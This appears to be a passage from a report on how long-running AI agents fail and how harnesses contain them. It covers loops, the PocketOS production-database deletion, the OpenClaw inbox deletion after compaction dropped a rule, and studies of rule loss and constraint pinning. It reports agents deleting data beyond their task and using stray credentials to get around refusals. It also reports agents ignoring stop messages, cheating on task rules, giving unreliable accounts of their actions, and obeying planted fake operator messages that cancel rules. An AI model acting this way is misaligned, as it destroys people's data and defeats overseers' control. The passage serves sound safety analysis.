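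On CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, runs with at least one loop failed 59.5% of the time on average across six models, while runs without loops failed 33.4% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%. Harder tasks may cause both loops and failures, so this gap does not measure how much harm the loops do.

Chen and colleagues trained models on pairs of actions from their own runs, teaching them to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the repeated one. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the share with loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In the small model, looping seems to have been mostly a symptom of being stuck, though the training did shorten the average run from 15 steps to fewer than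 five.

A harness rule that refuses repeated calls does not fix what causes the model to propose them. With such a rule, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it.

Shortening an agent's history makes loops more common. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, 29.0% of its runs contained a loop, compared with 57.3% when the harness summarised the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens. In a matched control on 300 histories, the model immediately repeated its latest tool call 3.3% of the time when the record of that call was present and 48.8% of the time when it was missing. Keeping a record is not enough to prevent repetition over a whole run, though, since a quarter of the runs with summaries repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context.

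Longer simulations show what can happen when an agent repeats a mistaken belief instead of a call. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but every model had runs that derailed.

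In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent believed that its orders had arrived before they had, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also wrongly thought that the business would fail after ten days without sales, rather than ten days without paying the fee. It searched for a support team that did not exist, and finally declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, but the agent still believed that the business was closed and tried to contact the FBI.

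Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and five runs of each model are too few to show how often such breakdowns occur. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending operations, later versions of the test last a simulated year and let several agents compete.

### Delegation without a limit

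Vending-Bench stopped its agents after 2,000 messages, but some deployed software has nothing to stop its agents. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, wrote a program that searches the source code of agent projects for cycles that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. It reported 74 such cycles in 6,549 projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

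Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 cases, followed by tool calls with 16 and conversations between agents with 14. Another five involved delegation or agents that evaluate each other's work. In an assistant published by Nvidia, for example, unlimited retries can start when the model returns an empty answer. The code adds a message asking for a real answer and calls the model again. Each failed attempt makes the history longer and the next call more expensive.

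Most frameworks for building agents can limit the number of turns, but the limit helps only if it covers the whole cycle. A cap on each sub-agent's turns, for instance, does not limit how many sub-agents the lead agent can start. If every agent starts four others, down to three levels, one request produces 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sub-agents. With 20 tool calls each, they can make 1,680 calls without any of them exceeding its own limit.

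The 47 projects are under 1% of the total, but the program can miss cycles, and Hou and colleagues found seven more among alerts from other tools. They looked for code that could keep running and did not measure the costs, though they mention blog posts and community reports of such loops in real deployments.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents in conditions closer to actual use, with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. The agents got into conversations that kept using up resources. They also readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition, so a short task could leave software running indefinitely.

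### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a long chain of model calls need not go wrong. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models given the whole puzzle at once had solved it reliably only up to five or six disks.

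The researchers' system, MAKER, uses a new call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The call receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position. It doesn't receive the reasoning behind earlier moves, so in the notation above, zₜ₋₁ is no longer part of the memory. A wrong position would still carry over, so MAKER also puts each step to a vote.

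For every move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, the chance that the right one wins is

P(correct step) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect run of a million moves is practically impossible with one answer per move. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The system used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

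Voting works only if the calls do not make the same mistakes. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the reasoning behind such answers is often confused. In one long answer, the model misread the position early on and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Repairing badly formatted answers is cheaper, but it let through more cases where two calls got the same move wrong.

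One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. Two of the three competing answers in that vote contained the same illegal move, because the model had misread which disk was on top of a peg. The two answers gave different resulting positions, so their votes counted separately. If the positions had matched, the illegal move would have had more votes.

The result depends on features that most agent tasks lack. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt, and say they tested execution, not the ability to work out a solution. The steps were known in advance, and each had one correct answer that a program could compare exactly. The researchers could therefore also measure the error rate on sample moves before the full run. MAKER settled each vote before making the move, so a wrong answer that lost the vote had no effect.

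In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the mistake was often in the plan or the task description. If a manager gives its team the wrong question, voting on each step makes the answer to that question more reliable. Likewise, ten calls given only the names of the two price lists would probably all vote to delete prices_old.csv, so opening the file would help more than another vote.

Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important real problems can be split finely enough. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide a task, which brings the method closer to recursive planning. With enough votes, the agents solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and reached the 95% target for six-digit numbers. But multiplication has exact rules for splitting the work and only one correct answer.

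## PocketOS: a production database deleted in nine seconds

The agents in the 95 failed runs worked in sandboxes, so a wrong plan did little more harm than a wrong answer. On a Friday afternoon in April 2026, a coding agent with access to a live database followed a wrong plan and deleted the database with a single tool call. The company that owned the database spent the weekend without its customers' recent bookings.

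PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider, and used the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

Two accounts cover most of what happened. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the deletion, while his customers were still without their bookings. Three days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane was angry and Railway was defending its product, so the points on which they agree are the most credible. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

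### From a credential mismatch to one request

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

Crane is the only original source for this part. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent chose deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated, but Railway probably saw only the final request, not the run that led to it. Crane later showed his rules file, the session log and the file with the access token to an interviewer for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. That gives his version some support, although ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents.

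To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a secret string that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete storage. Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to everything in the account.

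The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the name of the operation (volumeDelete) and the volume's identifier. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The two accounts agree on this, though the nine-second figure comes from Crane. Neither account explains how the agent got the identifier, or why a task in staging led it to delete a production volume.

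The accounts differ on the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. It is unclear from Railway's statements whether PocketOS's ordinary backups survived or only the off-site copy did.

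### What PocketOS lost, and for how long

On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS during those three months were missing from the restored database but were still in its payment system, which kept billing them.

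His post said that three months of reservations were gone. On Sunday he wrote that Railway had recovered the data (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that recovery took two days. Both figures can be right, because the 30 minutes exclude the wait before the two were in contact. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Crane still had no answer on whether recovery was possible.

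Reports also conflict on how much data PocketOS recovered. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* described lasting gaps in the data, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. Neither article mentions the restoration. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware says "apparently in full". A full or nearly full recovery is more likely, because Crane confirmed the recovery and had every reason to complain if it was only partial.

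The early version has persisted anyway. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), published in August, describes what appears to be the same case and says the backups could not be recovered.

The deletion therefore caused a weekend of disruption and manual work for PocketOS and its customers, who narrowly avoided permanently losing three months of records. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the case with two earlier deletions by coding agents, at Replit and DataTalks.Club. In all three cases, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data.

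### What would have prevented or undone the deletion

Any answer rests on reasoning about a single case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the evidence on containing agents consists of incident reports and organisations' own accounts, with no controlled comparison. The database experiments by Kaya and colleagues provide evidence on some of the links in that reasoning.

Crane stressed that he had used the best model on sale, but TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that his model, Opus 4.6, had been Anthropic's flagship only until mid-April. A newer model might make the mistake less often but could still make it. In July 2026 the Russian outlet SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

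Kaya and colleagues gave six small open-weight models database tasks that contained hazards. With the databases in their default configuration, the agents permanently destroyed protected data in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model. In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of one table.

One part of the study closely resembles the PocketOS case. The researchers gave the agents limited permissions and left an administrator's credential in a table they could read. Qwen3.5-9B found the credential in 70 trials and used it in 20, and Gemma-4-12B found it in 34 and used it in 4, mostly after the database had refused a request. The researchers counted these cases after seeing the data, and the models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6. Still, the result suggests that an agent using a stray credential to get around an obstacle is not a one-off.

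A narrower token could have prevented the deletion, depending on how it was limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits. Abdelwahab answers that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. The two seem to mean different kinds of limits, since Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, while Crane wanted restrictions on what it can do there.

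A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent, but Crane needed one to manage domains, which were presumably part of the production system. A token limited to production might still have let the agent delete the production volume. To keep the agent from using the token this way, it would have had to be limited to domain operations or kept out of files the agent could read.

Over-broad credentials can go unnoticed for a long time because most of their uses do no harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval of individual commands for agents that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables, but both were temporary tables that the developers meant to rebuild, so the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. The same access would have let the agents delete something important.

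Agents can also make mistakes within narrow permissions. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, giving agents only the permissions that the application needs (least privilege) stopped them from dropping whole tables on most database systems. On four of the eight systems where they tested it, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, it left the loss of original rows almost unchanged, because agents could still delete individual rows.

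Crane also complained that the API did not require any confirmation, such as typing the word DELETE. An agent can type that word too, so he asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent to the owner by text message. A message that named the production volume would very probably have stopped the deletion, because he did not want anything deleted.

The drawback of mandatory confirmation is that it would halt deployment scripts too, since they use the same API with nobody watching. People also turn confirmations off, as the three developers had done because the prompts interrupted their work.

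Separate backups would have limited the loss to whatever had changed since the last copy, though they would not have prevented the outage. Kaya and colleagues used scripts, with no AI model involved, to run 22 typical mistakes on four relational database systems. Restoring from the minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation recovered every protected row that had been lost.

PocketOS could not have counted on Railway's off-site copy. On 13 April, another customer had lost a volume through the same API operation, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

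A backup with a second provider also protects against failures of the first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund that kept its data only because it had a backup with a third party. The newsletter republished the story after Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, which took Railway offline.

Delayed deletion would have helped PocketOS most directly. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a changelog entry of 1 May, announced the same window for the API. Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

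This change makes such an error reversible but no less likely. Had it been in place on 24 April, the same agent with the same token and plan would still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane, who raised the alarm within ten minutes, could have restored the volume himself.

A 48-hour window works only if somebody notices in time. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is gone for good on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. The window also doesn't cover every way of losing data. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted the tables inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that this was a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguards apply to deleting the volume itself. In *Production Data Loss*, another customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), learned that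 the grace period does not cover a volume that a user wipes instead of deleting. An agent with a database password could therefore still do similar damage.

The delay also has a small drawback. In August a customer who wanted to delete an unneeded volume learned in the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that even Railway's staff could not shorten the 48-hour wait. The fixed wait helps protect against errors by agents, because an agent with a powerful token cannot skip it either.

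### Why written rules did not stop the agent

According to ServiceNow, PocketOS's rules file for the project told the agent never to guess and never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Cursor's own instructions contained similar language. The rule that the agent quoted after the deletion was about git, which developers use to track versions of their code, so its wording did not clearly cover a request to Railway.

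Written rules are weaker than permissions. In the notation from the first section, a written rule is only part of the memory mₜ, which also contains the error message, the task and everything else in the run. The rule makes the model less likely to choose the deletion, but nobody can calculate in advance by how much.

A permission check is part of T, which describes how the world responds to an action. If the token does not cover deletion, the server refuses the request and the state s does not change, whatever the model chose. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt real incidents offline and found that restating a rule left most of the harm in place, while user confirmation removed it.

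*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) scores reported AI losses by how well controls worked. It gives PocketOS a control score of C0 because rules reportedly existed but no technical limit protected production, either on the token or in the way Railway stored backups.

Enforced limits can also fail. Railway had built the 48-hour delay, but the older API endpoint bypassed it. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent kept running commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which should restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Limits also cover only the actions that somebody thought to restrict, whereas a general instruction to ask first can apply to situations nobody foresaw.

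### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. Its answer listed the rules it had broken and said it had "guessed instead of verifying". Many news reports led with this answer. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, head of the security firm Keeper Security, said the explanation was revealing because the agent had described how it guessed and bypassed explicit rules.

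The agent's apology is poor evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model answers such a question by generating text that fits its input. Here the input contained the rules, an accusing question from the user and, if the question came in the same session, the record of the deletion. The model has no separate log of the computation that produced the earlier tool call, so it could have written much the same apology whatever had led to that call.

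ServiceNow's interviewer therefore asked Crane whether the answer came from the same session or a new one. In a new session, the model would have had only the information it was given or could look up.

Parts of the agent's account can be checked against records, including the request to Railway and the absence of any instruction to delete. Its statement that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging cannot, although that statement seems to explain the most. Agents' reports can also be wrong about plain facts. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, at least 20% of the trials with damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns, and at least 4% of the reports that agents wrote missed or denied the change.

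### How much was the customer's fault

Many readers blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with too much access, according to Information Age. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". He had not meant to give the agent access, but the token was in a file that it could open, which amounts to access for security purposes. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway, even though Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* calls the poorly supervised agent only one factor in the disaster.

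The critics are also right that a person with the same token could have done the same thing. Railway's API treats a request from an agent exactly like one from a deployment script or a developer. A developer who pasted the wrong identifier into an API request would have seen no confirmation prompt and lost the volume just as quickly. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) objects that a human developer would usually see several confirmation prompts and think hard before deleting a production database, but that describes Railway's dashboard, not its API.

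Abdelwahab argues that, before sending a request, a person knows why they are running the command and what "production" means, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. The PocketOS agent went looking for a credential outside its task and used it without asking, which a careful developer would be less likely to do. This difference affects only how likely the error is, and one incident is not enough to estimate how much more often agents make it than people do.

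The size of the harm depended on a token that covered the whole account and an endpoint that deleted volumes without delay, both in place before the agent started its task. Memory, long plans and cooperating agents had little to do with it, and neither account of the incident mentions them.

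## Lost instructions when an agent summarises its own history

The PocketOS agent could quote the rules it had broken. Two months earlier, an assistant running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, deleted emails when the instruction not to do so was apparently no longer in its input.

The emails belonged to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. She described the incident on X on 23 February 2026, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

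As Willison describes Yue's screenshots, the agent was running commands to clear out old emails that were not on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) says it deleted more than 200 emails, Fortune (2026) says it deleted the entire inbox, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. The posts that Willison reproduces give no number. A comment in one of the agent's commands mentions trashing the messages. Mail services usually let users restore trashed messages for a few weeks, so the loss may have been temporary.

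Yue is the only source for the compaction explanation, because her screenshots show the deletions but not the summary. Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages she sent while it was deleting. According to PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware, other users told her that OpenClaw aborts when it receives a plain "stop". Her messages contained other words, so the harness may have treated them as ordinary text. If both explanations are right, the lost instruction made the error more likely and the stop command's narrow design prolonged it.

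### Why a summary leaves out a rule that still applies

According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), current agents compact their history either when it has nearly filled the token budget or at fixed intervals, regardless of what they are doing at the time.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) print the summary prompt they used with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It asks what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also asks for constraints that should persist, so a model can drop a rule even when told to keep such rules.

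Several things make a summary more likely to omit a user's rule. The user may have stated it only once, a hundred thousand tokens ago. Obeying a rule such as "don't delete anything yet" adds nothing to the history that repeats the rule, while each step of progress adds more text about the task. Salle and colleagues suspect that models write down what the agent needs to continue, and omit rules because they are needed only to continue correctly.

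The summary can also change the goal. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on Yue's case. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions and told the agent to wait, but the summary left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent reading that summary has no reason to think it needs approval.

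Next, the harness discards the old history. If the summary omits a detail of the code, the agent can open the file again, but a rule that the user gave in a chat message may have existed only in that history. The next compaction summarises the summary, so a dropped rule stays lost unless somebody repeats it.

Training does little to teach models to keep instructions in their summaries. *RECAP* (2026) explains that when developers train agents to compact their own history, the reward depends on the outcome of the whole task, which is only a noisy signal of any single summary's quality. If the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent followed a rule, a summary that omits the rule can score just as well as one that includes it.

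### Recreating the inbox deletion

Wang and colleagues gave an agent a simulated inbox, tools for listing, reading and deleting emails, and the rule "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Once the history exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent the agent a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

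In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the rule (37%).

The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages, so they are not fully independent. The agent did not receive the message to continue until after compaction, so its earlier behaviour is not a matched control. The difference between summaries with and without the rule is better evidence that losing the rule caused the deletions.

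Wang and colleagues tested whether other rules disappear too by inserting 15 rules into long chats, tool-using sessions and research runs. On average, the summaries and other shortened histories kept 17% of the rules. In a separate test with 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, no shortening method kept more than 28.6%.

Users can make a rule slightly more likely to be kept in a summary. Most summarising models kept a rule more often when it came late in the history. Starting the rule with "This is an important constraint" also helped, raising the share of rules that one summariser kept in tool-using sessions from 9% to 22%.

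### The same request with and without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, June 2026) comes closer to a matched control. Each test gives an agent a rule, then a series of harmless tasks, and finally a request whose obvious solution would break the rule. For example, the rule forbids emails to anyone outside the company, and the user then asks the agent to send a contract draft to an external lawyer. The agent answers with one tool call. The harness doesn't execute the call, but a program checks whether it would have the forbidden effect.

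Chen measures the effect of compaction as

Δ = v(C(H), r) − v(H, r)

where H is the history containing the rule, C(H) is its compacted version, r is the final request and v is the probability that the agent breaks the rule. The request and the acting model are the same in both terms.

The main experiment tested nine rules on seven models under seven conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,323 episodes. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never been given the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

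For five of the seven models, a language model then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These figures include episodes in which an attacker had planted text to crowd the rule out of the summary or get the summariser to omit it. When three judge models rechecked 81 episodes by majority vote, the rates were 0% and 40%.

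Chen also claims that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke rules in 59% of episodes after compaction and in 37% when they were never stated. Each condition had 27 episodes, so the difference is 16 episodes against 10, which could easily be chance. Across all seven models, agents were safer after compaction than with no rule.

In a smaller test, Chen separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of text length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without the rule, and never when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. The test rules out length as the cause in a short history, but not in one of several hundred thousand tokens.

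### Company rules and the choice of summariser

Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies and by 6 for safety norms. Five of Chen's nine rules were company policies that a model couldn't have guessed, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in languages other than English. The other four were safety norms, covering things that models often refuse to do because of their training, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

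When a summary drops a safety norm, the model's training still provides some protection. Training doesn't provide the same protection for a rule to wait for approval before deleting emails, because clearing out an inbox is normal and helpful. Even for safety norms, the protection is incomplete. Violations of the rule against deleting a production database, the kind of damage PocketOS suffered, rose by 14 points.

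Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke a company rule, with 15 episodes for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good result in the main experiment evidently came from its own summaries, because it broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's. Averaged over the acting models, agents broke the rule in 9% of episodes with GLM's summaries and 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summaries, they broke it in 29% of episodes when Claude acted and 55% when DeepSeek did. The summariser therefore mattered more, but the acting model mattered too, contrary to Chen's stronger claim that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure.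 A better acting model gives little protection if a weaker one writes the summaries.

A rule's position in the input can matter more than either model. Many harnesses leave the system message, a block of the developer's general instructions, unchanged when they compact the rest. When Chen put the rule in a preserved system message, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it came from the agent's memory and 33 when a tool had returned it. Users of a finished product often can't edit the system message, and Yue gave her instruction in the chat.

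### Good scores with missing rules

Salle and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether compaction harms agents running on commercial models during long tasks. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt software from its documentation and trained small language models. The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times in an average run.

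The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, barely changed with the compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse at reproducing papers when it compacted often. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

The software task had three rules against cheating: the agent could not copy the reference program, could not use the internet, and had to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of that rise probably comes from a change in which models remain in the average. GPT-5.3-Codex probably accounts for much of the late data because it summarised its history most often at the lowest threshold, and it dropped 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude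 Opus 4.6.

The scores could stay high because the agent could reread its code from disk after each compaction, and the score measured whether the program worked. A missing rule doesn't lower such a score. But the missing rules don't explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed, because it began before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may have less reason to write it down.

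Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions in which the agent compacted at least once, and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of the exclusions, such as an instruction not to touch a certain file, and 36% of the instructions on how to work. The study didn't measure whether agents went on to break the lost rules.

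### What repeated summaries do

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested what happens when a harness summarises the same material several times. They used 20 collections of instructions that developers had written for agents and published on GitHub. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised each collection over five rounds, halving the text each time. The prompt told the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five.

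Halving a text five times leaves about 3% of it (½⁵ = 1/32), so no summariser could have kept all the rules if they took up more space than that. If each round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only 4% would have survived all five. Rules that survived the first round were therefore more likely to survive later ones.

Two details make the 53% uncertain. The researchers cut off any summary that exceeded its token budget before scoring it, so a rule at the end of a long summary counted as lost even if the model had written it down. Their discussion of limitations also gives 19% to 42% for a single round, which doesn't match the main result. But human annotators were stricter than the automatic test, because a summary sometimes kept the key words of a rule but dropped a qualification.

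This experiment counted rules in text and did not observe an agent breaking them. Where the rules are stored also matters, because a harness can reload an instruction file from disk after every compaction, so the rules in that file need not depend on the summary.

### How severe the tests are compared with products

Chen used short histories and deliberately short summaries, which makes a rule easier to lose than in many products. Salle and colleagues report that most widely used agents summarise their history when it fills about 90% to 95% of the context window, although Chen cites reports of systems that do so after only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. OpenCode's request for a summary sets no word limit.

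When Chen allowed summaries of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke 7% of them. With 15 words, 23% survived and agents broke 28%. The 30% from the main experiment is therefore a poor estimate for a product that writes long summaries.

Short histories, by contrast, make a rule easier to keep. Wang and colleagues found that the best summarisers kept about 90% of rules in tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens. The share fell as sessions grew towards 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length. Long sessions are also compacted repeatedly, and in Chen's tests the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

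Chen also tested components of existing software for building agents. With DeepSeek as the model, agents broke the rule in 65% of 20 episodes with LangGraph's summaries and 95% with LangMem's. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the most recent messages, they broke it every time, because that method always discards an early instruction. These tests show that the problem isn't limited to Chen's harness, but DeepSeek was one of the two worst models in the main experiment.

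Summaries lost about one in three exclusions in the Claude Code sessions, which come closest to ordinary use. A lost exclusion does harm only if the agent later has a reason to do what was forbidden. Chen's tests always end with a request that gives the agent such a reason, but many real sessions never include one.

### Putting the rule back after each summary

A summary may drop rules, so the harness can preserve them instead, a method Chen calls constraint pinning. The harness stores the rules separately, exempts them from compaction and inserts them word for word after every summary. It then checks that the new context contains them. The rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a history of 10,000 tokens or more.

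Pinning reduced the violation rate from 30% to 0% across all seven models. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. In 84 tests with permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase under the limit, they completed 99%, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history.

A person or program first has to recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every message from the user and copy any constraint into a list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules. Rules that look like facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", are harder to spot. In tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of them, but 90% when asked instead whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe. Chen's method doesn't cover constraints that nobody has stated.

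An agent can break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the user's first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. The summary may already have described the task as deleting emails, in which case the agent had to choose between that description and the repeated instruction. Chen's tests avoid much of this difficulty because the pinned rule directly forbids the final request.

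The other weakness is that agents may accept a false cancellation of a rule. When Chen placed a message in the recent history that purported to come from the operator and replace the pinned policies, agents broke the rule in 17% of episodes. Adding a note that no message in the conversation could override the rule reduced this to 10%. Because an agent receives both the rule and the supposed cancellation as text, it has no reliable way to tell whether the cancellation came from the operator.

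Real cancellations cause a related problem. Yue's instruction was supposed to end when she approved the deletions. If the harness kept inserting it after that, it would block work she had allowed, but if the model decided when a rule had expired, the same false messages could end the rule early. Chen concludes that the operator needs a separate channel that text in the conversation can't imitate. For an inbox, that could be a delete tool that stays locked until the user presses a button, which would work even if the summary left out the instruction.

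## False entries in long-term memory

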